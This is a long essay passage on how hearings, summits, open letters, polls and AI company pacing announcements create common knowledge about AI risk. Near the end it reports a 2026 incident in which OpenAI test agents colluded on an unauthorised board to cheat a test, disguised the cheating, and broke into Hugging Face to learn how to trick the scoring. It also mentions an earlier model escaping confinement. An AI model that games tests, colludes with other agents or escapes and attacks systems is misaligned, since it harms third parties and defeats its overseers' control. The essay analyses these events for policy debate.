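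Senators who attend different hearings can also come away with different ideas of what the problem is. On 3 March 2026, a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help". Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) describes it as an attempt to turn the debate from doomsday to uses such as health care and manufacturing. A committee's chair chooses the subject of a hearing and has a large say over the witnesses, so an election can change what Congress hears. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reports that after the midterms, Maggie Hassan, the Democrat who will take over the Senate Homeland Security Committee, began preparing more hearings on AI.

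### Ten hours in New York

The New York City Council held a hearing on AI on 5 October. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to send representatives. The Council also invited three former insiders: Kokotajlo, Alex Turner (formerly at Google DeepMind) and Jacob Coxon (who had recently left Anthropic). SpaceXAI had responded to a subpoena but probably wouldn't send anyone, according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026).

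Coxon told the Council it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in human extinction. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Council Speaker Julie Menin then asked each company to give a number for the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI didn't know the number and didn't think it mattered whether it was 1 percent or 20 percent, because no such risk was acceptable. Menin called this answer "flippant at best". *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that none of the four companies could give a figure.

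Common knowledge of a number could have been useful because, as Katja Grace argued about fire alarms, people can act on a risk without looking foolish when everyone acknowledges it. If all four companies had named a risk of 10 percent in front of each other, none could later have dismissed a rival's worries as eccentric.

Even so, the companies wouldn't learn from a figure what their rivals meant to do. To address the coordination problem, the questioners could have asked each company whether it would hold back a dangerous model if the other three did the same. Representatives of all four were at the hearing and would have heard each other's answers. If all four had said yes, in terms specific enough for outsiders to check, each would have had a better reason to hold back. If one had said no, the others would have known that they needed a law.

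The hearing was also extremely long. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026) lists 106 speakers over ten hours and eight minutes, an average of under six minutes each. The transcript and recordings are free to download, so anyone can check what Dwyer said, but that doesn't mean everybody knows that everybody has read the transcript. Most New Yorkers who know about the hearing have probably seen a short news report or a clip, and they may not have seen the same one. Someone who saw a clip of Coxon predicting disaster would have quite a different idea of what had happened from someone who saw a company describing how AI improves people's lives.

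Council members had an easier task than senators because they could act on what they learned without waiting for the federal government. ABC News lists proposals to make companies disclose information about AI tools, require outside approval for AI systems in the city, and give whistleblowers a share of the fines when companies break the law. Menin doesn't need to be confident about what China will do to pursue these proposals, but a city council can't make the leading companies slow down together.

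### What governments signed

The relevant audience at an international summit is governments, and they are almost certainly paying attention. Diplomats negotiate a declaration line by line, so each government that signs knows what is in it and knows that the other signatories do too. It is less clear whether they all understand the words in the same way, and whether anyone can predict from a signature what a government will do.

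The four global AI summits so far have produced very different texts and lists of signatories.

| Summit | What the signatories declared | Who signed | Notable absences from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | The most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | None among the leading AI powers |
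| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Governments should work out which risks from AI are severe enough to need thresholds | 27 countries and the European Union | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI should be open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI should be secure and trustworthy, and everyone should share its benefits | 86 countries and two international organisations, including the United States and China | None among the leading AI powers |

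At Bletchley Park in England, the American and Chinese governments signed the same warning about catastrophic harm from AI. Afterwards, neither could plausibly claim that the other was unaware of the danger. The signatories didn't commit to limiting anything. On the second day, a smaller group that didn't include China agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that 30 countries support. Like the climate panel's reports, it can give governments a common account of the facts to argue from.

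In Seoul, ministers said they would develop proposals for risk thresholds before the next summit. Such thresholds could have given governments a shared warning sign, since they would have agreed in advance on what crossing one meant. But the statement from the next summit, in Paris, contained no thresholds and dealt mostly with access, sustainability and the public interest.

Everyone who followed the Paris summit could see that the United States and Britain had refused to sign its declaration. The refusals made it common knowledge that the governments disagreed, but not what they disagreed about. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the assembled leaders that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. Without these explanations, other governments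 would have had to guess at the two countries' different objections, because the list of signatories showed only that neither had signed.

A visible refusal can still be useful. A country that would limit its AI companies only if the United States did the same learns that it should wait or try to persuade Washington first. Countries that would act without the United States learn which partners they have left. China's absence from the ministers' statement in Seoul was easier to overlook because China had attended the summit and no speech drew attention to the omission.

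The United States and China both supported the New Delhi declaration, which was released late on the Saturday, a day after most people expected it, according to Fortune (2026). ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also lists Britain and Russia as signatories, and Vikaspedia (2026) gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. But the declaration contained only voluntary initiatives, such as pooling research, and no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported. The summit had also shifted its focus from AI's hazards to spreading its benefits, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). Governments that had disagreed in Paris may have moved closer together, or they may simply have found wording that committed them to less.

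### Being worried and being ready to act

When nearly every government signs a summit declaration on AI, it can become common knowledge that governments are concerned. Officials may still doubt that their counterparts will act on that concern, though people who want AI regulation often hope they will.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two governments are each deciding whether to limit their AI companies. All governments are worried, and they all know it. Half are also *ready*, meaning that they would impose limits if they were confident enough that the other government would too. The rest would never do so. A ready government has the payoffs of the email game (2 for acting together, −3 for acting alone), so it needs to be at least 60 percent confident that the other will impose limits.

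Without further information, a ready government thinks there is at most a 50 percent chance that the other will act. Acting would then earn it, at best, an average of 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5 points, so it does nothing. Two ready governments would both hold back, even though they share a fear and would both gain from acting together.

Now suppose both sign a declaration. What each learns about the other depends on who else would have signed.

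| Who signs the declaration | Chance that a signatory is ready | Average payoff from acting, if ready signatories act |
|---|---|---|
| Every government | 50% | −0.5 |
| Every ready government and one in five of the others | 83% | 1.2 |

In the first row, a signature is no evidence that a government is ready to act, because governments that will never act sign as readily as those that would. In the second, the text requires something most unready governments don't want to give, such as access for inspectors to their companies' data centres. Out of every 100 governments, 50 ready ones and 10 others sign, so five in six signatories are ready, and two ready governments that see each other's signatures can act together. Each still needs a reason to expect the other to act first or at the same time, because it is still an equilibrium for neither to act.

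A weak declaration may therefore attract more signatures than a demanding one but be less useful for coordination. But nobody would learn much from a declaration so demanding that even ready governments refused to sign it, either. The example also assumes that the ready governments face a coordination problem. If they would prefer to let others bear the burden of limits, they need inspections and penalties rather than better information about each other.

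The same gap appeared in Washington in 2026. In mid-September, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described lawmakers who had heard many warnings but didn't agree on a response. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reported that executives' increasingly urgent warnings were meeting political resistance. Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax". At the end of the month he announced an agreement for the leading companies to police themselves, according to *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (PBS News, 2026). A senator who watched the "Rogue AI" hearing the next day could be sure that many of her colleagues were worried, but she had much less reason to think they would pass a law that the president might veto.

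### Trump and Xi

Like eye contact, a meeting between two leaders creates common knowledge between them without a broadcast, because each knows the other has heard them. Publishing what they agreed lets their officials, companies and allies know it as well.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced this in statements the same day, so each could see what the other had told its own public. According to the White House, the two leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. They may still understand the term differently. When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump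 said they had discussed superintelligence but hadn't gone into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

News reports from Shenzhen left it unclear how far Trump and Xi had agreed on AI. BigGo Finance reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, though the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just beforehand. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasised their disagreement. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower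 agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

An official in another government could take all this as the start of serious cooperation, or as two rivals agreeing on little more than a phrase. Trump and Xi may know more because they talked in person, but a public statement by both of them would be stronger evidence than an interview with one side's treasury secretary. Either side would also find it hard to check an agreement about military decisions, because nobody outside a command centre can easily tell whether a person made the decision or just approved the software's suggestion.

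The incident channel may prove more useful than the declarations, even if few people ever hear about its use. Two officials on the phone can answer each other at once and ask what a word means, whereas the two generals could never be sure that their last message had arrived. If an AI system attacked networks in both countries, each government would want to know whether the other had caused the attack, and whether it was itself under suspicion. It would help if they had already agreed which incidents warrant a call.

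## Open letters, polls and company announcements about AI

People who read an open letter about AI learn who has signed it, but usually little about the technology. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence letter that called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wrote in their introduction that they meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took AI's most severe risks seriously.

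### Signing together

The organisers also wrote that people could find it hard to voice such concerns. A professor who fears looking foolish may be happy to speak as one of several hundred, and publishing all the names at once means nobody has to go first. More than 350 people had signed when the letter came out, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but none from Meta did, according to the launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks.

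A list of signatories is useful only if readers trust that the signatures are real. Two months before the Center for AI Safety released its statement, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Pranksters added false signatures to that letter, including one for Xi Jinping. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its staff checked each signature by email or personal contact.

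News organisations around the world covered the 2023 statement, and some, such as DW in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, quoted the sentence about common knowledge. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at the matter carefully, and in June he announced the summit that met at Bletchley Park. But he had met the heads of the three companies a week before the statement appeared, so it is hard to say what the statement added.

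*Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* quotes someone saying the statement "shows that it is common knowledge". The experts' concern was common knowledge, at least among people who follow AI, but LeCun and many others still disputed the danger itself. The signatories also hadn't promised to do anything. Elon Musk signed the earlier letter calling for a pause in the same month he registered a new AI company.

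The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) makes a more definite request, calling for a ban on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for the work and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The organisers again wrote that they wanted to create common knowledge, this time of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence.

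More than 700 people had signed at the launch, AFP reported in *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the number above 50,000. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute emphasized that pairing with good reason, because a Republican legislator who worries that her own side will attack her for restricting AI learns more from Bannon's name than from another professor's.

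The heads of the leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement but not the 2025 one. Calling a risk a priority had required little of them, whereas a ban would have stopped work they were doing. The 2025 statement made a clearer demand, but it lacked the signatures of the people best placed to meet it.

In July 2026, after a security incident at OpenAI, employees of AI companies wrote an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development deliberately. They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the total later reached 1,171. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he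 signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination mechanisms might be needed.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. They can influence how fast their companies develop AI, so they are part of the relevant audience as well as authors. Each now knows that the others have publicly acknowledged the same pressure, but not what the others would do about it. Those who added comments did so in a personal capacity.

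### What a poll adds

Fifty thousand signatures show that at least fifty thousand people agree with a statement, but not how many don't. Even if every signatory of the 2025 statement had been an American adult, they would have made up only about one in 5,000 American adults. A legislator can't learn from this what her own voters think, but she can from a poll of a random sample. The Future of Life Institute evidently saw the need for both, since its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), announced the signatories together with a poll showing that Americans didn't want superintelligence.

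The polling organisation AP-NORC reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (8 October 2026) that 64 percent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly.

The respondents answered separately, so they could learn one another's views only by seeing the results AP-NORC published. Suppose one adult in ten saw them. Someone who did can be 64 percent confident that her neighbour thinks AI is moving too fast, but only about 10 percent confident that her neighbour knows most people agree. If the neighbour will speak at a town meeting only when she expects support, the 10 percent figure is the better guide to whether she will speak.

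For some decisions, people only need to learn what others think. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) found that most young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did too. Men who were told the true figure were about nine percentage points more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. A husband who fears his neighbours' disapproval only needs to know what they think of working women, whether or not they know what everybody else thinks.

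Polls probably create more common knowledge in Congress than among voters, because politicians follow polls as part of their job and assume their colleagues do too. A senator could be fairly sure that most other senators knew the public was uneasy about AI. But AP-NORC asked about speed, and people can think AI is moving too fast without caring enough to change their votes. So the senator wouldn't learn from the poll whether her colleagues feared losing their seats over AI.

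### Two announcements on one day

A company can carry out the plans it announces, whereas people who answer a poll about AI development mostly cannot act on their answers. On 30 November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both published plans for developing AI more cautiously.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He argued for slowing down instead, and outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, allow testing and audits, and give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and govern the pace of the most capable models. He said Anthropic had already taken some steps alone to show that he believed in these principles.

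The most striking announcement was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the company's next model. (Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text.) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate by forecasters at the AI Futures Project that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

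Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies keep people in charge by agreeing on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". They also said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen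 if they didn't.

They did suggest a measure, perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before. A model that typically gives the next word in a text a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and a better model that gives it a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of about 5. Researchers often report the logarithm of this number, called the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and calls on Anthropic to do the same.

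Anthropic did so on 4 December, when Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, said he was "responding in kind", and offered to work on shared measures. The exchange resembles a conversation more than a broadcast, because each company now knows that the other has read its proposal and taken it seriously.

Kaplan didn't accept loss as a sufficient basis for a limit, though. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites OpenAI's data on two of its models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall capability. A company could therefore keep its promise to stay below a limit on loss and still keep racing in other ways. Mowshowitz adds that loss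 scores from different companies are hard to compare, because they depend on the training data and how each model divides text into pieces.

The companies may not mean the same thing by "pacing". In September, Altman responded to earlier calls for pacing by saying it didn't mean stopping innovation, Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Lifland, who also writes about pacing, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

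### Would each company slow down if the other did?

Whether announcements can help depends on what a company would do if it were sure its rival had slowed down. The table gives one company's payoffs in two versions of the choice, again with made-up numbers.

| This company's choice | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race (coordination problem) | 3 | 2 |
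| Race (free-rider problem) | 5 | 2 |

Suppose this company thinks the other will slow down with probability p. Slowing down then earns it 4p points on average. In the coordination problem, racing earns it 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Slowing down is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ p + 2, or when p is at least two thirds. If an announcement raises p from 0.5 to 0.8, slowing down goes from worse than racing (2 points against 2.5) to better (3.2 against 2.8).

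In the free-rider problem, racing brings 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, points. That is always at least one point more than the 4p from slowing down, even when the company is certain that its rival will slow down. An announcement therefore can't change the decision, however many people hear it. A rival that believes the announcement mainly learns that racing will now bring close to 5 points.

The companies may face a coordination problem. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that no one was willing to stop alone and that everyone had to coordinate to slow down. Altman and Brockman argued for shared rules so that cautious companies wouldn't fall behind. If executives believe they could lose control of superintelligence, winning a race to build it would be worth less to them than reaching it safely together.

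On the other hand, AI now does a growing share of AI research, so a company that kept going while its rival slowed down might gain a lead that the rival could never close, which would be worth a great deal to its investors. Executives also have reason to say they are racing reluctantly, whether or not they are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example, and that this induces others to race too.

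Calls for legislation don't show which situation the companies are in, because in either one they would prefer a law that made both slow down, which would give each 4 points instead of 2. The steps that Anthropic and OpenAI took alone don't show it either, because slowing down alone brings 0 points in both versions. Perhaps those steps were less of a sacrifice than the companies implied, or perhaps holding back a risky model is worthwhile whatever a rival does. The most useful evidence would be how a company behaved once it was confident that its rivals had slowed down, but no company has been in that position so far.

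Amodei has another method, which he calls a "Race to the Top", that could work even on companies that would rather race. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The method changes a rival's incentives as well as its beliefs, because irresponsible companies lose recruits. It is less clear that losing a few recruits would outweigh the rewards of being first to superintelligence.

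### Why a rival might not believe an announcement

Even in the coordination problem, a company that plans to race has a reason to promise that it will slow down. If its rival believes the promise and slows down, the company gets 3 points instead of 2. In 1990, Robert Aumann made this argument about a game with the same structure and concluded that the listener learns nothing from such a promise, because a player would make it whatever they intended to do. When the economist Gary Charness tested the idea with paid players in 2000, they usually coordinated after one of them sent a message. But they were playing for small sums, and AI companies may be warier.

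Suppose Anthropic thinks it equally likely that OpenAI plans to slow down or to race, and that OpenAI would certainly announce a slowdown if it planned one. The announcement raises Anthropic's confidence in a slowdown to two thirds only if a company planning to race would make the same announcement at most half the time. A promise that requires no sacrifice won't meet that condition, but a step that would set the company back might. A six-week delay is better evidence than an essay, though if it actually postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, a company that meant to race could accept it. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which would be harder to fake.

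As in the weak-link game, small doubts add up. If a slowdown needs three companies, and one of them thinks each of the other two is 80 percent likely to join, it should put the chance that both will join at 64 percent, just below the threshold. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so an agreement that left out Chinese companies probably wouldn't be enough.

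Checking can also help with a free-rider problem if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose every quarter for a year, and each slows down until it finds out that the other is racing, then races too. If both slow down all year, each earns 16 points. A company that races from the start earns 11 if its rival finds out after one quarter (5 + 2 + 2 + 2), but 17 if its rival takes three quarters to find out (5 + 5 + 5 + 2). Cheating therefore earns more only if it stays hidden for long enough. Checking also deters cheating only if the later quarters matter to the company. A company that expected to win the race for good by cheating once wouldn't fear what its rival did afterwards.

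The companies have begun to make checking easier. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations verify its safety practices and monitor such figures. If the evaluators reported their results only to Anthropic, a rival such as OpenAI would remain as uncertain as before.

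Evaluators also need to know what counts as slowing down. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes restricting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield warn that a company could relabel its work to evade the restriction, so they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. Classifying everything a company does as capabilities research would be simpler and harder to evade, but it would restrict safety work.

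### The antitrust suit

Companies that coordinate in public also take a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

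American law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, even if the agreement is unwritten or public. Companies may reach the same decision separately, and courts usually want more evidence of an agreement than similar behaviour. Public messages can be part of that evidence. In 1992 the US Justice Department sued eight airlines that announced future fares through a shared database, watched how their rivals responded, and then adjusted the fares. The department argued that the airlines were negotiating prices this way, and the airlines settled.

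The most useful message in a coordination problem is "we will slow down if you do", because it lets each company commit without the risk of going alone. But it also sounds the most like an offer to a competitor, which makes it legally riskier. A company that says only that it has decided to slow down for its own reasons takes less legal risk, but gives its rivals less reason to follow. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that companies could adopt "individually", which is closer to the safer kind of message, though the word may not have been chosen for that reason.

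The leaders disagreed about how much of an obstacle antitrust law was. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which promises companies may make to each other, but a law that set the limits itself would largely remove the problem, since companies wouldn't need an agreement to slow down if the law required it.

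## AI accidents, demonstrations and leaks

Accidents are unplanned, unlike legislative hearings and company pledges. People hear about an accident at different times and from different sources, and no organiser has told them what role to play. The four questions about hearings and summits still help to judge whether people can act together afterwards.

Whether an event creates common knowledge depends largely on how people learn of it. They may watch it happen, read about it weeks later, try a new technology themselves, or find out from a leak what insiders already knew.

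### Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is a useful comparison because Americans followed it together on television and pollsters had asked them about nuclear power before it happened. Early on Wednesday 28 March a valve stuck open, and part of the reactor core melted over the next few hours. Very little radiation escaped, but for days nobody could convincingly assure the public that the danger had passed. On Friday the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and well over 100,000 people left the area. Walter Cronkite told CBS viewers that evening that the world had never known a day quite like it. President Carter toured the plant on Sunday.

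People kept watching because they didn't know how the accident would end. Someone who lived near another reactor could be confident that her neighbours were watching too. She could also guess what they were thinking, because *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and an attempt to hide it, had opened twelve days earlier.

In a CBS News and *New York Times* poll in July 1977, 69 percent of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants. In April 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, 46 percent did. The polls were nearly two years apart, so the accident may not explain the whole fall. An organised movement was already trying to stop new plants, so newly worried people had a cause to join. On 6 May, at least 65,000 people marched in Washington.

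A partial meltdown near Detroit in 1966 had attracted little attention. The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, who studied decades of coverage, thought journalists in the 1960s had hardly any way to write about nuclear power except as a story of progress. By 1979, critics of nuclear power had given them several others. The accident at Three Mile Island that year also led Pennsylvania's governor to advise some residents to leave, which had not happened in Detroit.

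After Three Mile Island, the federal regulator stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year. A presidential commission reported within seven months and blamed poor training, badly designed control rooms, and a regulator too sure that the plants were safe. But utilities had already been cancelling reactors for years because costs had risen and demand for electricity had slowed, so it's easy to overstate the accident's effect.

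The industry's response may be the most relevant to AI companies. Before the end of the year, electric companies had founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains that executives had realised an accident at any one plant could shut down all of them. At a yearly meeting, the institute's president showed the assembled chief executives how each company's plants had scored, by name. The public never saw the scores, but an executive with a bad score knew that the relevant audience, his peers, had all just seen it.

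### How the Hugging Face break-in came out

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in was not televised, and Hugging Face had already responded to it when it told the public on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but did not name its developer. Axios still did not know who the developer was when it published *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) four days later.

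On 21 July OpenAI said the agents were its own. About a week later, Hugging Face published a 23-page report and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its first statement, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, as did the testing organisation METR. In September, International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) reported that warning signs had appeared two months before the attack.

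Accounts of the break-in changed as more details came out. In July, Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, described two models escaping and attacking. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated for METR, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the models had been running as about 1,200 agents, which used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a test. About 700 of them joined the attack. Early reports said the agents were after the test's answers, but the reason they gave most often was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. Someone who read about the break-in only in July would picture it rather differently from someone who read about it only in August, although both would know about it.

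Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that tested arguments for regulating AI in July and August. Most participants in the second round, on 13 and 20 August, hadn't heard of the break-in, even though newspapers abroad had already covered it and Hugging Face's chief executive had called it "very weird and unprecedented" in an interview reported in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). Focus groups aren't a random sample. But if fewer than half of voters knew about the break-in, someone who did know couldn't have been 60 percent confident that the next person did, which is the level of confidence Lizzi needed in the email game.

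Participants who learned about the break-in during the sessions often found it horrifying. In July the organisers had cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to show that catastrophe was plausible, but this hadn't convinced conservatives. In August they told the story of the break-in instead, and Engagious reports a sizable effect on both sides. The organisers had also rewritten other parts of the script, so the comparison is loose. The July participants had supported the six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

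Other polls also suggest that opinion didn't depend on the incident. Between 25 and 27 July, 63 percent of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, after the full reports and the Senate's "Rogue AI" hearing, AP-NORC found 64 percent, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The questions weren't identical. YouGov also asked after OpenAI's disclosure, so opinion could have jumped before its poll, but only within days of the disclosure and among people who mostly hadn't heard the news.

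Officials knew about the attack on Hugging Face. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called Altman in for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its data. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) reports that Alabama opened an investigation. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

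California can sue regardless of what Texas does, and the Commission can investigate on its own, so the break-in mattered to these bodies because of what they learned from it. The fifteen attorneys general may still have gained something from signing together, since none of them had to confront a powerful company alone.

### Warning shots and what people made of them

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay in the newsletter Digital Spirits, points out that little about the July break-in was new. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude to automate most of the work in several attacks. That winter, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had broken out of its confinement and posted on public websites. This resembled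 what OpenAI's agents later did, but the disclosure was deep in a 244-page document.

Digital Spirits suspects that the July incident got attention because the companies themselves said it mattered. Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) appeared the day after OpenAI disclosed the incident. By late August OpenAI was also calling it a warning shot, according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's AI Agents Went Rogue and Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). When the company responsible uses that phrase, a senator can repeat it without seeming alarmist, much as people could once repeat Stephen Hawking's worries about AI.

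I would be a mistake to put it all down to presentation, because the July break-in was also more serious than the April one.

 The agents attacked another company, and did so through a flaw that its defenders hadn't known about.

Toner called the risk of such an incident an "open secret" among AI developers, who had long expected one. Before July, a developer could discuss the risk with colleagues but would have struggled to convince a stranger that it wasn't science fiction. Afterwards, legislators could ask any AI company about it, and no company could plausibly claim it had never considered the risk.

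People who had heard about the break-in disagreed about what it showed. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, described hostile replies to a post about it. Some people thought the break-in was a marketing stunt. Others said that software has no intentions, or that the agents were only imitating hacker stories in their training data. A writer for Lawfare didn't think OpenAI had staged anything, but accused it of turning a failure into an advertisement for its models' power.

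*Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argued that the agents hadn't cheated or hacked and that OpenAI had simply failed to restrict them properly. The first claim fits poorly with Greenblatt's finding that agents worked hard to make their cheating look legitimate, though they rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

Someone who agrees with Higgins and someone who fears rogue AI can both want OpenAI to contain its agents better. A court can decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate without deciding whether software has intentions. But the two would probably disagree about slowing AI development, because a person who blames carelessness wants better security instead. Nvidia and more than forty other organisations focused on a different problem, which was that Hugging Face had needed Chinese models to defend itself because the leading American ones were too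 restricted to help. They formed an alliance to promote open security tools.

### A school in Minab

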